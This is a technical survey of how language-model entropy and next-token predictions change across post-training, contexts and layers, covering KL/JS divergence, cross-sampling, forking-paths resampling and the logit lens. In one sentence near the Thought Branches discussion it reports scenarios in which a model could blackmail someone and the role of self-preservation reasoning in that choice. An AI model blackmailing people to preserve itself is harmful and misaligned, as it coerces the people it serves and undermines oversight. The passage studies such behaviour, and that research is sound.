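Entropy can change over the course of a reply even if nobody changes the prompt or the weights. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's entropy on text that it generates with its average surprisal on human text. They call a model $\hat p$ entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

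$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\big[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\log \hat p(y)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is generated text and $y$ is human text, drawn from the true distribution $p^*$.

Base models, which have had no post-training, failed this test. Over continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, their surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of their own generations kept rising. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. Sampling occasionally picks a rare token, which makes the context less like the training data and the next prediction more spread out. For ordinary prose, their fitted exponent of about −0.05 means that making a model ten times larger reduces its calibration error by only about 11%. For code, the exponent is about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error.

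Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report the opposite trend. They measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of average entropy and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens at each step. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor usually fell as the reply went on, with or without post-training, and even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

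Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each group sampled. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together covered 90% of the probability. That removes most of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise. A third result fits this explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey generated text with the base version of Llama-3.1-70B at several temperatures. Entropy stayed roughly flat at the standard temperature of 1 and fell at lower temperatures, which make likely tokens more dominant.

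Yang and colleagues also tested whether the preceding text causes the fall in branching factor. They replaced the start of the context with an equally long run of random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the substitution and then declined again. The branching factor of the next step was also higher after a message with the unexpected news that an event had ruined part of a plan than after a message that all was going well.

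Lower entropy at the end of a long conversation than at the start may therefore be ordinary drift. A control conversation of equal length, sampled the same way, would show how much drift to expect.

### Entropy loss in post-training

Post-training usually lowers entropy much more than drift does. Yang and colleagues found branching factors two to five times lower in post-trained models than in their base versions, and in some cases about ten times lower at the start of a reply (1.2 instead of 12). Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised surprisal on human text. In the largest models, it pushed entropy below the calibrated level.

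No single training stage is responsible. The table compares supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The measures differ between rows, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Models | Measure | Fall at supervised fine-tuning | Fall at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor, stories | 42.3% | 20.5% |
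| OLMo-2 13B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor, stories | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| One model at three stages (Liu) | Token entropy | 10% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

The two Olmo 3 models went through the same sequence of training methods on different data, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where in that sequence the collapse happens depends on the data. The Think model's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models. Suppressing its written reasoning did not restore variety in its answers, so the reasoning format had not caused the narrowing.

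Liu attributes the collapse in meaning to DPO, but the evidence for this is weak. In the model behind the table's third row, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster rose from 0% in the base version to 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Even after DPO, 96% of questions still produced answers with more than one meaning.

Part of the fall in entropy may come from a reply's opening words. Yang and colleagues generated most of each reply with a base model, Llama-3-70B, but took single words from the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct wherever the base model's top choice had low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and they lowered the branching factor even though the base model's weights were unchanged. So new weights can lower entropy later in a reply just by changing how it begins. Measuring entropy under the old and new weights after the same opening would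 separate this effect from the rest.

### A model's own text and other models' text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that this loss of entropy depends heavily on the context, though researchers often treat it as a general property of post-trained models. They recorded five post-trained models in conversations where a small Qwen model wrote the user's turns. All five had lower entropy on their own turns than on the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats per token on its own chat text, about as uncertain as a two-way choice with odds of 99.7 to 0.3. On English web text it was 1.74 nats, equivalent to nearly six equally likely tokens.

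That comparison changes the author, subject and format at once, since the web text also lacked the chat template (the markers that separate user and assistant turns). G. and Lindsey therefore ran a more controlled comparison. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat each answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?". Each model then processed all five sets of answers under teacher forcing.

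Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just easier to predict, the other four models would also have had their lowest entropy on them. Sampling guarantees that a model has low surprisal on text it generated, but it doesn't guarantee low entropy, which depends on the spread of the model's predictions rather than on which tokens it sampled. But the gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on other models' answers was much smaller than the web comparison suggests, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of around 70 billion parameters.

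Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers whether they appeared as an assistant turn, as a user turn or without a template, and the assistant format lowered it further. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on these answers as on the other models' answers, and format affected it only modestly.

Each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text when a system prompt told them all to be pirates, or all to be scientists. In a test of eight personas on Llama alone, its entropy was lower when the persona in the prompt matched the persona that wrote the text, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

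The gap was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. G. and Lindsey also tested versions of OLMo-3-32B from throughout its training, each on its own replies and on those of the five models.

| Training stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower as an assistant turn, higher in the other two formats |
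| DPO | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower in all three, by a somewhat wider margin |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO normally train a model on text it did not write, so the effect doesn't seem to require training on the model's own output.

If a comparison of two model versions uses fixed text from the old one, the new version may have higher entropy simply because another model wrote the text. Scoring both versions on text from each of them would expose this artefact.

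G. and Lindsey interpret the gap as implicit recognition, meaning that the model's computation distinguishes its own text from other text and this affects its predictions. A weaker interpretation, which requires no representation of authorship, is that a model's own text consists of tokens with low surprisal for that model, and low-surprisal text leads to confident predictions. Their next experiments examine how much of the gap surprisal alone can explain.

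### How one token changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, recorded the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution, and appended one token from a chosen rank in that distribution. They recorded the token's surprisal $S$ and the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. For example, after the most likely token was "were", they could substitute "lived" or the less likely "built". They repeated this for twenty ranks in each context and fitted a straight line to the results:

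$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy after one token. On the right, $S-H$ is the excess surprise, the amount by which the token's surprisal exceeds its expected value, $H$. Dividing by $H$ puts confident and uncertain contexts on the same scale. The coefficient $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the relative change when the excess is zero.

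Suppose, for example, that $H$ is 1 nat, $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is −0.3. A token with a surprisal of 1 nat has no excess, so entropy falls by 30%, to 0.7 nats. A token with a surprisal of 3 nats has an excess of 2 nats, which adds $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ to the −0.3, so entropy rises by 0.1 nats, to 1.1 nats.

The fit covered 20 chat prompts on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 50 web passages on the same model without a chat template, and the same 50 passages on the base model. The slope $a$ was similar in all three conditions, so post-training changed the response to surprise very little. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for the web passages on both models but strongly negative for the chat prompts, so post-training also made entropy fall even after an unsurprising token, at least in chat.

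G. and Lindsey attribute the negative intercept to chat formatting. But the chat prompts also differed from the web passages in content, and every chat measurement came at the very start of a reply, so the design cannot isolate the template's effect. Because the chat measurements cover only the start of replies, the fit also does not imply that entropy falls by a constant fraction at every later token. Both sides of the equation are divided by $H$, so pooling contexts with different entropies can create some correlation by itself. Comparing several tokens within one context avoids this problem.

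The experiment shows that the choice of token affects the next prediction's entropy. It doesn't show that surprise is the reason, because "lived" and "built" also differ in meaning and may lead to sentences that are more or less predictable. To separate the effect of surprise from that of meaning, G. and Lindsey kept the text the same and changed the hidden states.

### The entropy direction that did not control entropy

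They first looked for representations of entropy and surprisal in the hidden states at layer 21. They grouped the states by the entropy of the next-token prediction, and separately by the surprisal of the token just received, then averaged each group. Both sets of averages formed an ordered curve from low values to high ones, so both quantities can be read from the hidden states. The curves changed direction almost completely between a model's own text and another model's text, even when the weights and chat format were the same.

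They then steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by pushing its hidden states towards one of these averages while the model ran. If the entropy representation set the output's entropy, steering towards the average for 0.9 nats should give output entropy of about 0.9 nats, and a plot of output entropy against target should have a slope near 1. The slopes were 0.011 on chat text and 0.035 on web text. Across targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Steering towards the averages for surprise instead moved output entropy in the same direction as the target, and by roughly the same amount.

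So the representation defined by its match to output entropy hardly affected output entropy, while the representation of the last token's surprise did affect it. A probe for entropy would have worked on these hidden states, but a researcher who relied only on the probe could easily have named the wrong cause, because the quantity that best matches an output doesn't necessarily produce it.

In the entropy test, G. and Lindsey steered layers 4 to 20 at one and a half times the distance to the target average, while in the surprise test they steered layers 0 to 39 at half the distance. The wider range of layers may explain part of the contrast between the results. The positive result shows that altering the surprise representation can change entropy. It doesn't show that this representation lowers entropy on a model's own text, which would require removing the representation and checking whether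 the gap disappears.

Other components regulate entropy directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final MLP of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they add little to any logit. But they make the hidden state larger, and the final normalisation then scales the whole state down. This shrinks the logits together, which spreads out the probabilities but rarely changes which token is most likely.

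To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, once with the normalisation scale free to adjust and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *INTRYGUE* (2026) later found that fixing 30 entropy neurons at their averages consistently lowered entropy in generated answers, while fixing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. Entropy neurons can change entropy a great deal while the model's top choice stays the same, which is the reverse of the blind spot described earlier.

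### Prefilled replies and reports about them

Entropy also changes when someone else writes the start of a model's reply, which is called a prefill. G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts, one open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). For all eight open prompts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 50 replies concentrated on fewer topics than its base version's. When they prefilled replies with a few words such as "Haggis is", the instruct model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open prompt than after the specific one in all eight pairs. In the base model the pattern was reversed.

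G. and Lindsey suggest that the post-trained model's topic is already determined before the reply begins, and that the prefill conflicts with it. For the base model, a prefill may only narrow the range of possible topics.

The model could also report prefills. G. and Lindsey told it in a system prompt that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to judge at the end whether they had. If this verdict and the entropy relied on the same surprise signal, changing that signal should change the verdict. They tested this with a form of activation patching, replacing the stored attention data for the user's prompt (the keys and values that later tokens draw on) with that from the paired prompt.

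When the prefill was about haggis, they swapped in data from the prompt that asked for haggis. In the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite swap made the model report a prefill where there was none, in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap. Both swaps worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it.

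They then split the patch's effect on the attention output into two parts. Adding only the part that lay along the representations of entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remaining part reproduced the full effect. The model's explicit reports therefore used a different pathway from the one through which surprise affects entropy. This means that asking a model whether it wrote a passage can't replace measuring its entropy on that passage, or vice versa.

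G. and Lindsey say they don't know how a model distinguishes its own text, which could involve style, character, stored intentions or a mixture. They also don't know how the surprise representation alters entropy, or why training on other sources' text is enough to produce the effect. Several experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all the models were well behind the frontier, and the prompts were simple. They did not test agents, whose contexts alternate between the model's own words and large amounts of outside text such as files and tool results.

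## Comparing next-token predictions across two models or two contexts

Entropy summarises one prediction at a time, so it may not reveal a change in which tokens are most likely. A researcher can detect such a change by comparing the probability of each token in two predictions at the same position in a text. The two predictions may come from different weights, such as a base model and a post-trained copy, or from the same weights with and without an earlier sentence.

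### Log-probability difference, KL and JS divergence

Call the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$. For a single token $v$, the log-probability difference is

$$\Delta(v) = \log Q(v) - \log P(v).$$

This is the fall in the token's surprisal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages this difference over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its new probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_v Q(v) \log \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}.$$

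The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

Suppose a new system prompt moves the probabilities of three tokens from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The first token loses 1 bit of log-probability, the second gains 1 bit and the third stays the same. The KL divergence is therefore $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.30$ bits. The midpoint is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and both distributions have a KL divergence from it of

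$$0.6 \log_2 \tfrac{0.6}{0.45} + 0.3 \log_2 \tfrac{0.3}{0.45} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits},$$

so the JS divergence is also about 0.07 bits. Entropy is 1.30 bits before and after, although the most likely token has changed.

KL divergence usually depends on the order of the two distributions, although in the example it is 0.30 bits either way because two tokens trade probabilities. If a model refuses with probability 0.99 before a change and 0.5 after it, and otherwise complies, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 2.3 bits and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.9 bits. The first is larger because it weights tokens by the new model's probabilities, and the new model complies half the time, which the old one almost never did. The JS divergence is 0.28 bits in both directions and can't exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats), whereas KL divergence is infinite if the weighting distribution gives nonzero probability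 to a token that has zero probability under the other.

Neither divergence shows which tokens gained probability, which matters when the question is about a sentence the model wrote. One method in *Thought Anchors* (2025) blocks all attention to one sentence of a model's reasoning, reruns the model on the same text and computes the KL divergence at later sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that this measures the change in the whole distribution at a later sentence's position rather than the effect on that sentence. Blocking the earlier sentence could change the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write and leave the written tokens as likely as before. The log-probability difference on the written tokens measures the effect on the sentence itself.

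### Raw logits and truncated distributions

Logits look like an easier thing to compare, since the model computes them directly. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax function divides the constant out. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give identical predictions. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on all the others:

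$$\log p(v) = z_v - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}.$$

A token can have a higher logit after a change and still be less likely. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options and both start with a logit of 0, raising "Yes" by 1 and "No" by 3 cuts the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.12. The gap between two logits in the same prediction equals the log odds of one token against the other, so researchers can compare that gap, or the log-probabilities, across models and contexts.

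Another problem is that researchers often don't keep the full distribution, because storing more than 100,000 probabilities per position takes a lot of memory and many systems sample from a truncated distribution anyway. Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows how this truncation affects JS divergence with $p = 0.7$ and two possible tokens.

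| Old prediction | New prediction | JS, full | JS, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.72, 0.28) | (0.68, 0.32) | 0.001 bits | 0.18 bits |
| (0.72, 0.28) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.13 bits | 0 |

In the first row, a tiny change crosses the 0.7 threshold, so truncation removes the second token from one prediction and keeps it in the other. In the second row, truncation removes that token from both and hides a real change. The truncated values correctly describe what a system with this sampling rule would write, but they can misrepresent how much the underlying prediction changed.

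Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, truncated the distributions for a different reason. They fine-tuned Llama models on factual questions and compared the first token of each answer with the original model's prediction. The original model often gave high probability to words such as "the", which would have dominated the comparison. They therefore took both models' logits for the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and applied the softmax to each set. This removes the uninteresting change in how answers begin, but also any answer that the original model favoured and the fine-tuned one dropped from its top ten.

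On this measure, Llama-3-8B moved closer to the original as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240, then further away with more. The versions furthest from the original also did worst on questions that the original could answer. Ye and colleagues then intervened on the weights of a version trained on 1,920 questions that the original never got right. Resetting the 20% of parameters that had changed most raised its accuracy from 45% to 55%. Some of the weight changes were therefore harmful, but neither result shows that the divergence caused the errors.

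### How the reference text changes the answer

A per-position divergence also depends on the text that leads up to each position. For KL divergence, there is an exact rule. If $Q$ and $P$ now stand for two models' distributions over whole responses, and $q_t$ and $p_t$ for their predictions at position $t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim Q}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\big].$$

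The expectation is over text written by $Q$. Averaging the same quantity over text from $P$, or from a third source, doesn't give the divergence between the two models' responses, and may miss situations that arise only in the new model's text. JS divergence can't be written as such a simple sum, because the correct mixture at each position depends on how likely each model was to write the text so far.

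By the same rule, small divergences add up. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 positions comes to 10 nats for the response. The response's log-probability is then on average 10 nats higher under the model that generated it than under the other, and a gap of 10 nats means the response is about 22,000 times as likely.

Which model wrote the text also determines the sign of the average log-probability difference. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models with copies trained by reinforcement learning. The distributions of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly the same whichever model wrote the text. The log-probability difference had a positive tail on the trained model's text and a negative tail on the base model's, which the paper presents as evidence that the measure captures the direction of training. Much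 of this contrast would appear for any two different models, because text is on average less surprising under the model that wrote it. If $Q$ is the trained model and $P$ is the base model, the average difference is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ on text from $Q$ and $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ on text from $P$.

### Where reinforcement learning changed the predictions

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, March 2026), the same team's most detailed study, measured divergence at each token position. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two copies trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. One copy was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which restricts changes to the model less. DAPO has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it lets each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further.

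Each trained model answered every problem in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 32 times. The team then ran the base model and the trained model over these answers and computed the JS divergence between their next-token predictions at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

These figures come from predictions truncated at $p = 0.7$. Meng and colleagues classed a position as highly divergent if its JS divergence exceeded 0.1. If that threshold is in nats, the tiny change in the first row of the truncation table would count as highly divergent. But most positions also had near-zero divergence when Meng and colleagues used estimates of the full distributions. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

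On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to choices about how to format the answer and when to stop. Individual responses varied widely around this average. The word itself did not reliably predict divergence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at highly divergent positions, but the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence.

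Where the base and trained models' predictions differed greatly, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. These rare cases may still matter, since DAPO produced more of them and also improved accuracy more.

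To judge whether reinforcement learning is selective, it helps to compare the average difference between the two models' predictions with the average after another kind of training. A low average doesn't show selectivity by itself, because much of any text is nearly certain once the previous words are known, such as the end of a word or the next symbol in an equation, and two competent models will agree there.

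### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model's predictions diverged sharply from the base model's at many more positions than the DAPO model's did. The divergences were also larger and were spread across the whole response, and the model promoted unlikely tokens more often. So fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model's predictions close to the base model's.

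Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while reinforcement learning used only the correct answers to determine rewards. The supervised model in the table was trained on solutions without extended reasoning.

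| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from base, mathematics questions | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence from base, instruction-following questions | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Instruction-following score (base model: 69.2) | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The version that moved further also lost much of its ability to follow instructions. In one example, where the prompt asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens changed rank in a supervised model's reply and 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong to mathematical reasoning and don't help write an email.

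Each model wrote its own text for the rank comparison, so counts of changed tokens partly reflect the length and style of the replies. The supervised model also learned to imitate another model's words, while the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own, so the gap between them could come from the source of the training text as much as from the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers would separate these two effects.

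### The claim that training mainly changes uncertain predictions

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that reinforcement learning works mainly through a minority of high-entropy tokens, which they called "forking tokens". They had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step, had the highest average entropy.

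They then trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and measured its entropy on the same set of responses throughout training. At the end, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy had also been in the top fifth for the base model. Entropy had changed mainly at positions where it was high before training.

They also changed the training by computing updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. On AIME 2024, this raised the trained 32-billion-parameter model's score from 55.8% to 63.5% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 45.2% to 50.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed. Using only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

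Meng and colleagues partly agree with the 2025 claim. The positions that training left unchanged were mostly ones where the base model was already confident. SimpleRL mainly changed uncertain predictions, as the claim implies, but DAPO changed predictions across a wide range of entropies, including some about which the base model had been confident. A comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models suggests that one training setting is one reason for DAPO's wider range. Raising the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, from 0.2 to 0.28, made a larger share of the changes fall on confident predictions.

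The two groups also measured different things, since entropy can stay the same while a prediction changes. The restricted-training experiment shows which positions give a useful training signal, not where predictions change. All positions share the same weights, so an update computed at an uncertain position can also alter a confident prediction elsewhere. High-entropy tokens may well be responsible for the learning even if it also changes predictions at other positions.

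### Cross-sampling: swapping token choices between two models

Divergence shows where two models' predictions differ, but the difference may not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues tested whether it does by having two models generate one response together. In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates each token unless the JS divergence between the two predictions exceeds a threshold. The trained model then supplies that token, and the base model continues from there. In reverse cross-sampling, the trained model generates by default and the base model supplies the tokens at the divergent positions. They also capped the number of tokens supplied this way, after which the default model finished the response alone.

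The table gives the number of tokens that had to change for accuracy to reach roughly the other model's level.

| Test and training method | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
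| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per response with the SimpleRL-trained model's choices raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's. In the other direction, replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens per response with the base model's choices removed the whole gain. These counts exclude swaps where the second model chose the same token as the first. Including those swaps raises the first count to 75.

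Replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy only slowly, so the choice of position matters. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, which suggests that the gain comes from many token choices rather than a single decisive one. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, but they led to different reasoning later.

Forward cross-sampling shows that the base model can write more than 90% of a correct solution when the trained model supplies the rest. It doesn't show that the base model could already solve these problems by itself, because the trained model has to run at every position to find where the predictions diverge and supply the replacement tokens.

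The team then tried giving extra weight during training to the tokens whose predictions were changing most. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight instead to the tokens whose predictions were changing least raised it to 44.9%. The team takes the first result as evidence that the tokens changing most are especially important, but the two gains are so similar that this experiment doesn't show that.

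*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* used a similar procedure to compare three rules for choosing which tokens to replace. The rules replaced a base model's token when entropy was high, when KL divergence was high, or when the trained model gave the chosen token a much lower probability than the base model did. All three recovered the trained model's accuracy by replacing 5% to 30% of tokens. The third rule, based on log-probability, needed the fewest replacements, at about 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy. This is further evidence that the important changes aren't confined to uncertain positions.

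However, the log-probability rule has a built-in advantage because it replaces a token sampled from the base model only if the trained model disfavours that token. The other two rules depend only on the position, so they also replace tokens that the trained model would have produced anyway. These unnecessary replacements may explain part of the ranking.

### Forking paths analysis: resampling from a chosen token

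Cross-sampling needs two models. With a single model, a researcher can instead change one token and let the same model continue. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed this into a method called forking paths analysis. They first generate one response, the base path, and record the likely alternatives at each token. For each position $t$ and each likely token $w$, they keep the text before $t$, put $w$ there, and sample many continuations. Another language model extracts the final answer from each. This gives $o_{t,w}$, the distribution of final answers after choosing $w$. Averaging over the possible tokens gives the distribution at that position:

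$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}.$$

For example, suppose a model asked to name the British head of state begins by stating the current year. It writes "2021" with probability 0.3 and "2024" otherwise. It then answers "Queen Elizabeth" 90% of the time after "2021" and 5% of the time after "2024". Before the model writes the year, the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05$, or about 31%. If it writes "2021", the probability rises to 90%. This increase is the effect of writing "2021" compared with drawing the year afresh from the model's own prediction.

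Bigelow and colleagues look for such jumps by measuring how far $o_t$ has moved from its starting point and fitting a statistical model to detect sudden changes. In a second analysis, they look for forks the model did not take, where a likely alternative would have led to a different answer. When GPT-3.5 answered one multi-step question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, when the distribution concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks.

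Here a forking token is one that changes the outcome, whereas Wang and colleagues used the term for any token with high entropy. A token can have high entropy without changing the outcome. For example, a model may be evenly split between "so" and "thus" and reach the same answer either way. An unlikely alternative can also change the outcome at a position where entropy is low.

Researchers can apply the same idea to whole sentences. *Thought Anchors* measures how much a sentence affects a later one by resampling from the earlier sentence onward. It compares how often the later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when the earlier one stays and when the model writes something different in its place. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that it matters whether the replacement is sampled from the model, since edits the model had not generated had small and unstable effects on decision-making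 tasks. The paper also counts how many resamples it takes to remove a sentence's content for good, because a model may express the same idea again later. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, though a reader could easily mistake them for the motive.

Cross-sampling and resampling are interventions, and they show which choices in the text cause a behaviour, but not which internal computation made those choices. If a trained model writes "But" where its base version writes "So", inserting "But" has the same effect on what follows whether an attention head, an MLP layer or a general change in style produced the preference. Explaining the preference requires looking inside the model at the position where it arises.

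Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) began to study this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, using the open-weight Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one example, the model had to calculate the profit or loss on a book sale. At token 114 it wrote "loss", and the distribution of answers shifted sharply from the correct "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering the hidden states could often produce the correct answer before that token, but almost never after it. Across the positions in this example, steering success correlated moderately with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer without steering ($R = 0.57$).

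Forking paths analysis can require generating millions of tokens for a single response, so Zur and colleagues tested whether hidden states could predict its results. They trained one linear probe to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's hidden state at each token, and another to predict it from Gemma-2-2B's hidden states on the same text. On ten questions, the predictions had an average KL divergence from the measured distribution of 0.11 for Llama's states and 0.19 for Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available to another model from the text alone. Llama's probe may have done better because only Llama's states contain some of the information about the coming answer, or because Gemma, a smaller model, represents the text less well.

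## Following one token through the layers

A researcher can find where in the network a preference for one token over another arises by following one token position through the layers. This is usually the last position in the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there. The hidden states at that position, $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_L$, form a trajectory with one point per layer.

Much of this movement is the same whatever the prompt. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and recorded the last token's path through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths stayed close together. A rotation and a stretch fitted to all the paths predicted the state several layers later fairly well from the state at one layer, and the remaining error looked random. When they kept only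 the 256 directions in which the states varied most after each layer, the output's KL divergence from the original output was about a tenth of the divergence between outputs for unrelated inputs.

The bundle comes from training. When Sarfati and colleagues randomly reset the model's weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the states stayed near their layer-12 positions. Strings of random tokens followed a path close to that of real text, though a linear classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. A large movement between layers therefore doesn't show that the model is doing anything specific to the prompt. To study a behavioural change, it makes more sense to compare two paths at the same layer.

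### Turning a hidden state into a prediction

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, translates each state on the path into tokens by applying the model's own output step early. It takes the hidden state after layer $\ell$, applies the final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding matrix $U$ and converts the resulting logits into probabilities:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

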